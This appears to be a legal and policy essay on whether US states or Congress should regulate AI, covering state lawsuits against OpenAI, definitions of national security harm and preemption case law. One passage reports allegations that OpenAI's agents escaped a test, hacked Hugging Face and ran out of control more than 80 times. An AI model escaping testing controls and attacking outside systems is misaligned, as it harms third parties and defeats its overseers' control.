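If every state writes its own rules, companies have to follow all of them. Frazier applies this complaint to frontier models. Training a frontier model can take months and enormous amounts of computing, so no developer can train a separate one for each state. When two states impose different requirements on training, the developer has to build a single model that satisfies both, and everyone else in the country gets that model, possibly late.

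Fu and Phillips-Robins agree that model development suits uniform rules, because a model is expensive to build, cheap to supply to each additional customer, and much the same product in every state. They see less need for uniform rules on mortgage-screening software and self-driving cars, where states have long experience and local conditions vary.

How much this matters depends on the laws in force. Most bills fail, so the more than 1,000 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025, which opponents of state regulation often cite, are a poor guide. The Center on Tech Policy at New York University, cited by Fu and Phillips-Robins, found that 41 states passed 107 AI laws in 2024. Apart from those on sexual imagery and political advertising, many imposed little or nothing on private companies. For example, sixteen states set up bodies to study AI, and fifteen created programmes to fund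 AI research. Only Colorado placed significant requirements on AI development.

In November 2025 Bullock judged that the state AI laws then in effect placed no significant burden on developers or on the businesses using their systems. He called worries about overregulation speculative, much like worries about catastrophes from future AI. His judgment about the burden is now somewhat out of date, because California's law on frontier models had not yet taken effect and New York and Illinois have since adopted their own. The Illinois law includes outside oversight of developers.

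Few measurements exist of what state AI laws cost developers, and Frazier gives none. The closest he comes is citing a study of the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, by Rebecca Janßen and colleagues, who found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect. But the GDPR is a single regulation for the entire Union, and it replaced a collection of national laws. The study is therefore evidence that a strict rule can be expensive, but it does not show that differences among rules cause the expense.

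Frazier's point about training runs applies only to state laws that dictate how a model must behave. A company can publish a safety plan and report an incident to officials in Sacramento without retraining its model. Even for laws that dictate behavior, the number of different standards matters more than the number of laws. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that car makers in the 1960s found they could manage two emissions standards, California's and everyone else's, but no more. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois are so similar that they are close to a single standard.

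That similarity weakens the patchwork objection, but it also leaves the states with less to learn from one another, so a defender of state regulation cannot argue both that the laws are alike and that states learn from their differences.

The patchwork of state laws is much larger for deepfakes than for frontier AI. Only three states have frontier laws, while many more passed laws on AI-made sexual imagery or political advertising in 2024 alone. Many deepfake laws put little burden on companies because they punish the person who made the fake. But anyone who objects to differences between state laws in themselves should object to state deepfake laws before state frontier laws. The usual compromise instead accepts state deepfake laws and opposes state frontier laws.

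### Officials who answer to the people harmed

One argument for giving states a share of the authority over AI is that people who suffer a harm should have real influence over those who decide what to do about it, and they have more influence over state officials than over federal ones. Voters in every state elect their legislature, and in 43 states they also elect the attorney general. If a chatbot gives a teenager in Omaha fatal advice, the parents can complain to a Nebraska official who needs their votes. In Congress, Nebraska has five of 535 members.

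The attorneys general who sued OpenAI gave this as a reason for filing separately. Brenna Bird of Iowa said her state's consumer law lets her sue on behalf of every Iowan a company has hurt. Mike Hilgers of Nebraska wanted "Nebraska parents" on a Nebraska jury to judge what had happened in Nebraska.

Frazier argues that accountability instead favours Congress whenever a rule changes a product for everyone. Legitimate government depends on the consent of the governed, he says, and a state rule on training would burden people in other states, who have no vote there. A supporter of the states can answer that an Iowan harmed by an unregulated model did not consent to that either, and that Congress can still overrule any state that goes too far. This answer is fair, but it relies on Congress acting, which Kobach treats as unlikely.

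A more practical objection to leaving AI regulation to attorneys general is that they choose their targets, and a famous company is an attractive one. OpenAI responded to the suits by asking for policies that cover "the entire AI industry — not just one company", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). That is a reasonable complaint about lawsuits, but a state legislature could address it by passing a law that applies to every developer.

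This argument fits deepfakes best, since the victims are often identifiable people in one place, such as a candidate for mayor or a girl at a particular school. The victims of a catastrophe cannot be identified in advance and could live anywhere, so the national electorate best matches the people at risk. State officials would still answer for deaths in their own state, so the argument gives them some role in preventing catastrophic misuse, but not a better claim than Congress has.

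### What states can do without an AI law

The debate over preemption focuses on laws that mention AI, but states also have general laws against deception, fraud and threats to public safety. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each used such laws to sue OpenAI in their own state's courts. All but Arizona's are Republicans. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight attorneys general coordinated the suits and used the same outside lawyers, and that the complaints share long identical passages.

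The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, especially parents, that its products were safe when they were not. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicide and violence, fed delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

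According to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026), Nebraska sued under its Consumer Protection Act, its Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act and its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act. None of these laws is specifically about AI. The states also accuse OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, meaning that its conduct endangers community health, according to Stanciuc's *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (2026). Florida had used similar grounds in June, when it became the first state to sue OpenAI. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, it also claimed negligence and strict liability, which holds a manufacturer responsible for a defective product even if it was careful.

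Most of this is ordinary consumer protection, but the October suits go further. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bird then led 15 states in demanding an explanation, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Her October suit includes a separate count on testing autonomous agents. Idaho alleges that OpenAI's recklessness has created "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Some of the states want judges to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

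California followed in November with a suit against OpenAI that was entirely about dangerous testing, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and public nuisance. It describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days, and alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Private groups can use the same unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other advocacy organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under it in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

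These are allegations, and judges may decide that a consumer statute does not cover experiments inside a laboratory. A deception claim would also fail against a company that openly warned that its model could help a terrorist, however dangerous the model was. Public nuisance law is more promising because it concerns the danger itself, and a court can order a company to remove it before anyone dies. A damages award after a mass poisoning would come too late and might exceed what the company could pay.

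The cases are also more about agents that acted without instructions than about people who deliberately misused a model. The claim in the October suits closest to catastrophic misuse is that ChatGPT helped users plan violent attacks, including mass shootings. General law has limits for deepfakes too. For example, a New Hampshire jury acquitted the consultant behind the fake Biden call.

The suits are hard to fit into the proposed divisions of state and federal power. Frazier encourages states to police "unfair and deceptive practices" but would keep them out of frontier development, and the FRONTIER Act would leave consumer protection to the states. A state that sues under consumer protection law, asking a judge to stop OpenAI from building a self-improving model, is policing business practices and intervening in frontier development at the same time.

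## Telling national security harms from ordinary harms

If the federal government regulates national security harms and the states regulate the rest, someone has to decide which harms threaten national security. American law has no single definition of national security. A 1980 statute on classified evidence defines it as "the national defense and foreign relations of the United States", but almost any large attack could count as national defense. OpenAI's 2024 letter against SB 1047 gave only examples, namely chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and mentioned their "potential international implications".

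People usually call a harm a national security matter because of its scale, the weapon involved, a foreign perpetrator, victims in many states, its effects on foreign relations, or the need for secret information to judge it. A harm often meets some of these six criteria but not others.

### What each criterion includes and leaves out

The most obvious criterion is scale. A pandemic or a month-long blackout would count as a national security harm, and a fake picture of one person would not. But road accidents would also count, because they kill roughly 40,000 Americans a year, even though the states license drivers and set most speed limits. Anyone who uses this criterion must also decide whether to count the harm from each incident or the total, because sexual deepfakes injure people one at a time but there are a great many of them.

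A criterion based on the type of weapon would pick out the four kinds of risk on OpenAI's list. It would cover a failed attempt to make nerve gas in a garage, even if nobody was hurt, but not the truck bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995. It would cover a cyberattack only if computer code counts as a weapon.

Whether the perpetrator is foreign is a poor test for a national security harm, although it makes many crimes look like security matters. The test would include an email scam run from abroad against a retiree in Tampa, which is ordinary fraud. It would exclude the Oklahoma City bombing, which Americans carried out, and the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people and which the FBI attributed to a scientist at a US Army laboratory.

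Harm to people in many states is a good reason for a federal law on interstate commerce, but it is a poor sign of a national security threat. Contaminated lettuce from one farm can make people ill in twenty states, while a nerve gas attack might harm people in only one city.

If national security harms were defined by their effect on foreign relations, they would include a forged recording of an American general threatening Japan. They would also include routine state decisions that anger another government. Texas strained relations with Mexico in 2008 by executing a Mexican citizen, yet murder is still a state crime. A home-grown attack with only American victims might not affect foreign relations, so the definition could exclude it.

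The need for secret information is different because it applies to particular tasks rather than to a whole subject. To judge whether a model gives real help with a pathogen, an official may have to compare its answers with classified research. But an official in Sacramento needs no security clearance to check whether a developer has published its safety plan. Both tasks concern the same biological attack, so under this criterion federal experts can take part of the work and leave the rest to the states.

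### Six cases

Suppose a man in Phoenix uses an AI model to help him grow a contagious pathogen and releases it at an airport. Biological weapons are on everyone's list of national security harms, and the attack could kill people in many states and abroad. But the perpetrator is an American acting alone, and a pathogen that did not spread from person to person might kill as few people as the anthrax letters did.

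The cyberattack on a town's water supply resembles real events. In late July 2026, hackers disrupted technology at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to CBS News (*U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*, 2026). They also attacked systems in other states, and some utilities told customers to boil their water and switched to manual operation (Lyngaas, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*, 2026). CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, later counted more than 100 targeted systems that month. None of the attacks it knew of, which spanned at least 12 states, had caused significant disruption (SecureWorld, *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*, 2026).

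The damage to a single town could be slight. In Algonac, Michigan, hackers attacked the cellular modems that connect the water plant to its remote controllers. The city contained the attack and approved an $8,850 security upgrade (Topping, 2026, *Algonac, Michigan, water plant hit in cyberattack on cellular modems*).

Federal agencies have evidence that AI helped attackers of this kind, but not that it helped in Algonac. On 19 August the National Security Agency, the FBI and three other agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against a common type of industrial controller made by Siemens (WaterISAC, *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory*, 2026). *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the controller played a key role in the attacks on water systems. Experts told Sabin that AI mainly helped the hackers exploit existing weaknesses faster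 and with less expertise.

The hackers' identity is also uncertain. In April the EPA (2026), the federal environmental agency, had joined three other agencies in warning of Iranian-affiliated attacks on water systems. After the Minnesota attack, utilities received a memo that mentioned Iran but gave no direct evidence that Iran was responsible (DiMolfetta, *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*, 2026). Three weeks later, investigators still only suspected groups linked to Iran (Jones, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign against US water systems*, 2026).

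If a man in Boise makes a nude deepfake video of a former girlfriend and posts it online, the harm to her may be severe, but it meets none of the six criteria. If he used a website whose owner lives abroad, one might argue that the case has a foreign perpetrator, but that would not make it a threat to the nation. The Take It Down Act covers such a video anyway, so Congress can have good reasons to legislate on a harm unrelated to national security.

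The New Hampshire robocall had a more public target. NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) identifies the consultant as Steven Kramer of New Orleans, who had worked for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's rivals for the nomination. The Phillips campaign denied involvement. Kramer faced 11 state charges of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate, and told the jury he meant the calls as a warning about AI. Lingo Telecom, the telephone company that delivered the calls, agreed to pay a separate $1 million fine.

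A fraud in a presidential primary matters to the whole country, but Kramer was an American who deceived voters in one state, and understanding his technique required no secret information. If a Russian agent had commissioned the same recording, many people would call it an attack on national security, even though New Hampshire voters would have heard the same call.

In June 2025, an impostor used the same technique against American diplomacy. They opened an account on the messaging app Signal under the name marco.rubio@state.gov and used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* (2025) reports that the impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. The State Department did not know who was responsible, but thought the aim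 was probably to gain access to information or accounts. It linked a different impersonation campaign that year to Russian intelligence, but considered the two unrelated.

The influence campaigns, which OpenAI described in October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, are the clearest case of foreign involvement. Russian operators trying to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that some of their false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. The operators also said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement had sided with the Nazis. News of one event led a Polish member of the European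 Parliament to suggest an entry ban on the nationalist's supporters.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, mostly on the war between the United States and Iran. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) adds that OpenAI thought this campaign looked like the work of a firm for hire.

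These campaigns are weaker examples of deepfakes than the two imitated voices. The Iranian operators produced text, and the Russians used AI-made fakes in only a minority of their work. Writing a script for a recording is also different from cloning a real person's voice. But an operation that already forges documents could easily add a cloned voice.

The table applies the six criteria to these cases.

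| Case | Scale | Weapon type | Foreign perpetrator | Victims in many states | Foreign relations | Secret information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack with AI help | Potentially huge | Yes | Possible | Likely if contagious | Likely if it spreads abroad | Needed to judge some of the model's help |
| AI-assisted cyberattack on one town's water | Usually small | Only if code counts | Suspected in 2026 | No, unless part of a wider campaign | Yes, if a foreign state did it | Useful for finding the attacker, not for basic repairs |
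| Intimate deepfake of a private person | One victim | No | Rarely | No | No | No |
| New Hampshire robocall, 2024 | Thousands of voters | No | No | No | No | No |
| Rubio impersonation, 2025 | Five known targets | No | Unknown | No | Yes | Probably, to find the culprit |
| Russian and Iranian campaigns, 2026 | Wide reach, uncertain effect | No | Yes | Mostly aimed abroad | Yes | Little; OpenAI found them through its own accounts |

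If scale is the criterion, the biological attack is a national security harm, but the attack on a town's water is an ordinary harm, like all the deepfakes. The two criteria with a foreign element would count the Rubio impersonation and the influence campaigns as national security harms, and might leave out the man in Phoenix. Only weapon type can separate both attacks from every deepfake, provided that code counts as a weapon.

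Whether the perpetrator is foreign is also a poor basis for deciding which government's law applies, because officials may not know who the perpetrator is. If Minnesota had authority over domestic hackers but not foreign ones, it would not have known in August 2026 whether its law covered the attacks on its water systems. A law on AI developers has to apply even earlier, before any attack.

### Bond and the chemical weapons statute

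In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court had to decide what counts as a chemical weapon. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned in 2006 that her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, was pregnant by Bond's husband. She stole an arsenic-based chemical from her employer and bought another toxic chemical on Amazon. Over several months, she went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on the car door, mailbox and door knob.

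Both chemicals can kill in high doses, but Bond wanted only to give Haynes a rash. The chemicals were easy to see, and Haynes avoided them every time but one, when she burned her thumb and rinsed it with water. The local police took no action on her complaints and eventually told her to call the post office. Postal inspectors installed cameras, which recorded Bond stealing an envelope and putting one of the chemicals in the muffler of Haynes's car.

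Federal prosecutors charged Bond with stealing mail and with using a chemical weapon. The second charge rested on a 1998 statute that carried out an international treaty against chemical weapons. The statute defined a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals, and banned using one except for peaceful purposes such as medicine or research. Bond received a six-year prison sentence, The New York Times reported. In 2011 the Supreme Court let her argue that the prosecution had invaded the authority of the states, and three years later it reversed her conviction under the statute.

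All nine justices agreed with that result, according to SCOTUSblog's *Bond v. United States*, but for different reasons. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for six of them in *Bond v. United States* that the statute did not cover her crime. States are mainly responsible for local crime, so courts should not read a federal law to cover purely local crimes unless Congress clearly indicated that it should. Pennsylvania already had laws against assault, reckless endangerment and harassment. Roberts added that under the government's reading, a parent who thought about poisoning the family goldfish with vinegar would be guilty of possessing a chemical weapon.

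The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014) explains that the Court decided what Congress had meant and avoided deciding how far Congress's power extends. Justice Antonin Scalia thought the statute's definition plainly covered Bond and would have held that Congress had no power to apply it to her. He also complained that the majority had made the law unintelligible, and asked whether household detergent, if it is not normally a chemical weapon, becomes one when somebody uses it to poison a neighbourhood water fountain.

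Roberts had partly answered this. The chemicals Bond used might be chemical weapons, he wrote, "if used, say, to poison a city's water supply". That would endanger far more people with the same chemicals. The Court's decision therefore depended on how Bond had used the chemicals, and with what purpose and result, as well as on their type.

This makes weapon type a much less clear criterion than it first appears. If the law defines a weapon by its chemical properties, using a toxic chemical in a quarrel between former friends becomes a matter of international arms control. If the law also considers the circumstances, courts have to draw a line somewhere between poisoning a door knob and poisoning a city reservoir, and that depends largely on scale. A court can at least do this after the crime, when it knows the facts. A developer whose model answers questions about toxic chemicals does not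 know whether the next user is planning petty revenge or a massacre, and may have to rely on the same safeguard for both.

*Bond* also does not support the idea that states must stay out of the gravest cases. The ruling protected Pennsylvania's authority over a minor poisoning from federal intrusion. Had Bond killed hundreds of people by poisoning a reservoir, the federal statute would probably have applied, but Pennsylvania could also have charged her with murder.

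### Whether catastrophe and deepfakes fall on opposite sides

These cases test premises 2 and 3 of the argument for the compromise, which are that catastrophic misuse is a national security harm and that deepfakes are not.

Premise 2 is mostly sound. If an AI-assisted attack killed thousands of people, almost everyone would call it a security emergency, even if the attacker was American and every victim lived in Arizona. That judgment depends on scale, but a small attack can also be a security matter if a foreign government is behind it. Catastrophes and national security threats therefore often overlap but are not the same.

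Premise 3 is false if it means that no deepfake is a security harm. Someone who convincingly impersonates the secretary of state in a message to a foreign minister might obtain secrets or cause a diplomatic crisis. Capital Brief reports that the State Department saw "no direct cyber threat" to itself in the Rubio impersonation, so the danger in that case was only potential. But most of the danger from catastrophic misuse is also potential, so a defender of the compromise can hardly dismiss the impersonation for that reason.

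The premise could instead be that most deepfakes are not security harms. That is surely true, since so many are sexual images or ordinary scams. But it supports state authority only over most deepfakes, and leaves open who should deal with the rest.

Another way to keep both premises is to define a national security harm as a very large attack, or one with an especially dangerous kind of weapon. That definition would exclude the Rubio impersonation and include the biological attack. But it would weaken the case for premise 1, which gives national security to the federal government alone. People usually defend that premise by arguing that a country needs one foreign policy, one military command and agencies that can keep secrets. Those reasons apply well to someone deceiving foreign ministers in Rubio's name, but less well to a man in Phoenix with a homemade pathogen and no foreign connections.

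The argument works only if "national security" means the same thing throughout. If it means very large or especially dangerous attacks, premises 2 and 3 are plausible, but premise 1 needs a new defence. If it means foreign threats and state secrets, premise 1 is easier to defend, but some deepfakes count as national security harms and some catastrophes don't.

A defender could argue that only the federal government has the money, laboratories and vaccine stockpiles to deal with a very large attack. This is a strong reason for federal leadership, but not for stopping a state from taking precautions that require none of those resources.

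The attacks on water systems show that local officials can be left to handle much of a security problem. Sabin recounts that the EPA tried to require basic cybersecurity measures at water utilities during the Biden administration, but withdrew the policy after legal challenges from states and industry groups. Hackers suspected of working for a hostile government then attacked towns, and local officials had to restore the equipment and decide what to spend on better modems. Algonac could replace a modem without knowing who had attacked it, but federal agencies still had the important job of investigating Iranian hackers, which the town could not be expected to do.

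### The typical case

The compromise is best defended by conceding that the line between security harms and ordinary harms is inexact. Catastrophic misuse is typically a security matter, and deepfakes only sometimes are. Legislatures often have to rely on such generalisations. For example, they set a minimum driving age, although some fifteen-year-olds would drive better than some adults, because testing everyone's maturity would be expensive and unreliable.

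Sorting AI harms by category has a similar advantage. A state prosecutor who receives a complaint about a cloned voice can start work without knowing whether a foreign intelligence service made it. If one did, federal agencies can take over under their own laws. A developer would know that the federal government sets the rules on biological weapons, whether the attacker is foreign or domestic. The system can handle the Rubio impersonation as an exception, and a few such exceptions do not make sorting by category incoherent.

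This is a reasonable account of which government should lead on which subject. It also explains why a single deepfake with diplomatic consequences does not refute the compromise.

The objection is that whether a harm is typically local or national does not decide who may legislate on it. Intimate deepfakes are typically a local matter, yet few people conclude that Congress should not have passed the Take It Down Act. By the same reasoning, states may legislate on a harm that is typically national. Anyone who wants to exclude states from regulating catastrophic misuse therefore needs another reason, one that applies to states and not to Congress.

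The exceptions also matter more when a rule excludes one government. Under such a rule, Arizona would have to leave a home-grown plot to Washington, even if federal officials had missed it, because other plots usually have foreign connections or national consequences. Similarly, if only the federal government could regulate deepfakes of federal officials, the state whose governor the Rubio impostor contacted would have to leave that case to Washington, even though the impostor may have been trying to get into a state official's accounts.

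A harm can be national without being exclusively federal, as the murder of President Kennedy shows. When Lee Harvey Oswald shot him in Dallas in 1963, killing a president was not a federal crime, and Texas charged Oswald with murder under its ordinary criminal law. The killing was as clearly a matter of national security as almost any crime, but that was not enough to take the case away from Texas. Two years later, Congress made killing a president a federal crime and required a state to suspend its own case when federal authorities assert jurisdiction. Texas would have to give way today because of that requirement.

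## Whether states may regulate matters that touch national security

Texas would give way today only because Congress passed a statute. That matters for premise 1, that national security belongs to the federal government alone. People who call national security "a federal matter" may mean that states have no power over it even where Congress has passed no law, that states had the power until a federal law displaced it, or that states have the power but should not use it.

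The claim that states lack the power to regulate matters that touch national security needs support from the Constitution or the courts. The claim that federal law has displaced a state's law has to rest on a specific federal law. The claim that a state should hold back is a judgment about consequences, which no court will enforce.

### What the Constitution forbids

Article I forbids states to make treaties or to license private ships to attack an enemy. Without Congress's consent, they also may not keep troops in peacetime, or go to war unless an enemy has invaded or is about to. None of these prohibitions concerns weapons that private people make. According to Justia's *State Laws Affecting Foreign Relations*, some scholars think the prohibitions are evidence against a general ban on state involvement in foreign relations, since such a ban would have made it unnecessary to forbid treaties.

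The Supreme Court has often described federal power over foreign affairs in broad terms, writing in 1942 that power over external affairs "is not shared by the States". But the Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Limits on States’ Power over Foreign Affairs* (2022) reports that states keep offices overseas, have imposed sanctions on Russia, and sign pacts with foreign governments, including some on border security with Mexico and technology transfers with China. National security also includes threats that may not involve foreign relations, such as domestic attacks.

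Perhaps the best precedent for premise 1 is *Pennsylvania v. Nelson* (1956). Pennsylvania had convicted Steve Nelson, a Communist Party organiser, of sedition against the United States, and the Supreme Court ruled that the state could not enforce its sedition law against him. But the Court relied on three federal statutes against subversion, which it thought left no room for state laws on the same subject, so *Nelson* is a case of displacement. Even so, the Court said states could still protect themselves against sabotage and attempted violence of all kinds.

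### Inheritance, Burma and Holocaust insurance

*Zschernig v. Miller* (1968) is the only case in which the Supreme Court has struck down a state law for intruding on foreign relations without finding that the law conflicted with an established federal policy. An Oregon resident had died without a will, leaving heirs in East Germany. Under Oregon law, the state would keep the property unless the heirs proved that Americans could inherit there on equal terms and receive the money in the United States. The heirs also had to prove that East Germany would not confiscate their inheritance.

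To apply this law, Oregon's judges had to assess foreign governments. In one case they ruled against Bulgarian heirs because Americans could get money out of Bulgaria only with a licence that its national bank might refuse arbitrarily. Bulgaria complained to the State Department. In other cases the judges distrusted Czechoslovak officials but believed the Polish ambassador, after considering the US government's attitude toward Poland at the time.

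In the East German case, the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that the law did not unduly interfere with foreign relations. The Court struck the law down anyway, because it seemed to make it unavoidable for judges to criticize authoritarian governments and it affected international relations "in a persistent and subtle way". Justice Potter Stewart added that such a basic question could not depend on the State Department's view from one day to the next. Justice John Harlan would have decided the case under a 1923 treaty with Germany and called the majority's constitutional reasoning untenable.

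The Court has never overruled *Zschernig*, and the Congressional Research Service notes that appeals courts still apply it. But an AI safety duty does not much resemble the Oregon law in that case. A California official can review a developer's plan for preventing biological misuse without judging whether a foreign country's courts are fair. A French developer would have to follow California's rules to sell there, as a French maker of car seats already does. A state law would resemble Oregon's much more closely if it let developers sell their models only in countries that the state's judges considered democratic.

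In 1996 Massachusetts tried to pressure Burma's military government by restricting state agencies' purchases from companies that did business there. The law in effect put a 10 percent handicap on many of those companies' bids. Three months later Congress imposed its own sanctions. A trade association with 34 members on the state's blacklist sued, and in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) the Supreme Court found that the state law obstructed the federal one in three ways.

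Congress had let the president lift or suspend sanctions, but the Massachusetts law had no end date, so the president could not offer Burma full relief in a negotiation. Congress had authorised a ban on new investment by Americans, but Massachusetts also penalised foreign companies and ordinary trade. Congress had told the president to develop a joint strategy with other countries, some of which were complaining to the World Trade Organization about the Massachusetts law.

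Massachusetts argued that Congress had implicitly permitted state sanctions by not forbidding them. The Court rejected this argument, which should worry states that regulate AI. Suppose Congress let the president decide how much testing American developers must do, so that he could relax the requirements if China pulled ahead. A state that permanently required the full set of tests might lose in court for the same reason Massachusetts did, even if the federal statute had no preemption clause.

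In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the federal policy came from the president without a vote in Congress. Many European insurers had never paid out on life insurance policies that Jews bought before and during the Second World War. California ordered every insurer doing business in the state to disclose the policies that it or a related company had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, or lose its licence. Meanwhile, President Clinton agreed with Germany on a 10-billion-mark foundation to compensate victims of Nazi-era companies, and promised to try to persuade state governments to treat it as the only route for such claims.

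The Court held, by five votes to four, that California's law interfered with the president's foreign policy. As FindLaw points out, none of the agreements specifically ruled out state disclosure laws. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, did not want judges to become "the expositors of the Nation's foreign policy". Denning and Ramsey (2004), in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi and Executive Preemption in Foreign Affairs*, argue that the majority's reasoning had almost no basis in earlier cases or practice.

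California's insurance law looks more like an AI transparency law than Oregon's or Massachusetts's does, because it required companies to disclose information as a condition of doing business. But it covered claims that two governments had already agreed how to handle. In a footnote, Justice David Souter suggested distinguishing a state that simply takes a position on foreign policy from one that acts within a traditional state responsibility and also affects foreign relations. In the second case, a challenger would have to show a conflict with federal policy. Requiring developers to guard against a poisoning of the state's own residents falls into this second category, though Souter only suggested the distinction.

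If a president agreed with China that both countries would keep the results of their most dangerous AI tests secret, a state law requiring developers to publish those results would be vulnerable to a legal challenge. The state could probably still require developers to have a safety plan.

### Who regulates nuclear power

Federal law bars states from regulating radiation safety, with a few exceptions that Congress has allowed. Nuclear technology was a federal monopoly until 1954, when Congress let private companies build reactors under federal licences. In *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development* (1983), the case about California's ban on new plants, the Supreme Court held that the Atomic Energy Act gives the federal government control over radiation safety in the construction and operation of a plant. States keep authority over whether the plant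 is needed, the reliability and price of its power, and land use.

California defended its ban on new nuclear plants on economic grounds, arguing that nobody could predict the cost of nuclear power without a way to dispose of the waste. The utilities suspected another motive, because the legislature had passed the ban as an alternative to a ballot measure that openly cited danger to California's land and people. The Court declined to look for a hidden motive, partly because legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons. It also noted that a state could stop new plants anyway by refusing them permits, one at a time, on economic grounds.

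States would have a similar option if Congress took over the regulation of AI safety completely. A state that distrusted frontier models could refuse permits for new data centres, citing higher electricity prices, and a court might not ask whether that was the real reason.

Lawsuits for injuries are another exception. Karen Silkwood worked at a federally licensed plutonium plant in Oklahoma, where she became contaminated in 1974. After she died in a car crash, her father sued the company, Kerr-McGee, and a jury awarded $10 million in punitive damages. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp*, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that state law could allow such an award even though the state could not regulate the plant's safety. The Court found from the history of the Atomic Energy Act that Congress had meant to preserve these remedies, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1984).

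The result is odd, because a $10 million penalty changes a company's behaviour at least as much as most regulations do. Oklahoma could not write a rule for handling plutonium, but an Oklahoma jury could punish the company afterwards for handling it badly. A federal law that displaced state safety rules for frontier models might likewise still allow many injury suits, if Congress wrote it that way.

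In 1990 the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a state claim by a nuclear laboratory technician who had lost her job after reporting safety violations. The claim could affect a company's decisions about nuclear safety, but not directly or substantially enough for federal law to displace it. State laws protecting AI employees who report dangers might survive a federal safety law for similar reasons.

Virginia went further than California and banned uranium mining. A company that wanted to mine a deposit near Coles Hill argued that only the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission could regulate the dangers of uranium. In *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), the Supreme Court upheld the ban by six votes to three. The Atomic Energy Act gives the commission authority over uranium only after its "removal from its place of deposit in nature", and mining comes before that.

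The six justices disagreed about how much a state's motives should matter in such cases. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for three of them, warned against searching for hidden intentions. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the other three, thought he had gone further than the case required. All six agreed that Virginia's reasons made no difference here, because the Act did not regulate mining on private land.

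Virginia may ban uranium mining out of fear of radiation, but California may not set its own radiation limit inside a reactor. This boundary follows the wording of a detailed statute rather than any general theory of national security. Congress has amended that statute several times and could move the boundary by amending it again.

The nuclear cases show that Congress can take away states' power to regulate the safety of a dangerous technology. They are weaker evidence that states lack that power before Congress acts. The federal government owned nuclear technology before sharing it with private companies, whereas private companies built frontier models while already subject to ordinary state law.

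### Chemical plants and state weapons crimes

State laws on chemical plants and weapons of mass destruction offer a test of whether states must leave catastrophic harm to the federal government. An attack on a plant that stores chlorine could kill thousands of people, and federal agencies have the best intelligence on who might try. In 2006 Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security power to regulate security at high-risk plants. Plant owners had to assess how terrorists might attack and submit a security plan, roughly as SB 1047 would have required AI developers to assess and plan for misuse.

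New Jersey already had its own requirements. In 2007 the department claimed that its rules overrode any state law that frustrated their purposes, and New Jersey politicians objected. Congress sided with them that December and amended the statute so that states could set stricter security rules unless there was an "actual conflict" with the federal ones. It kept that provision when it rewrote the programme in 2014. So Congress chose minimum federal standards, which states could exceed, for a terrorism risk that could cause mass casualties.

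The federal chemical security programme expired in July 2023, when Congress failed to renew it. New Jersey's rules did not depend on it, which is an advantage of letting two governments regulate the same danger. But those rules applied to plants in New Jersey, whereas a frontier model has users in every state. The example therefore shows that a state may regulate a catastrophic security risk, but not that it may do so when most of the people affected live elsewhere.

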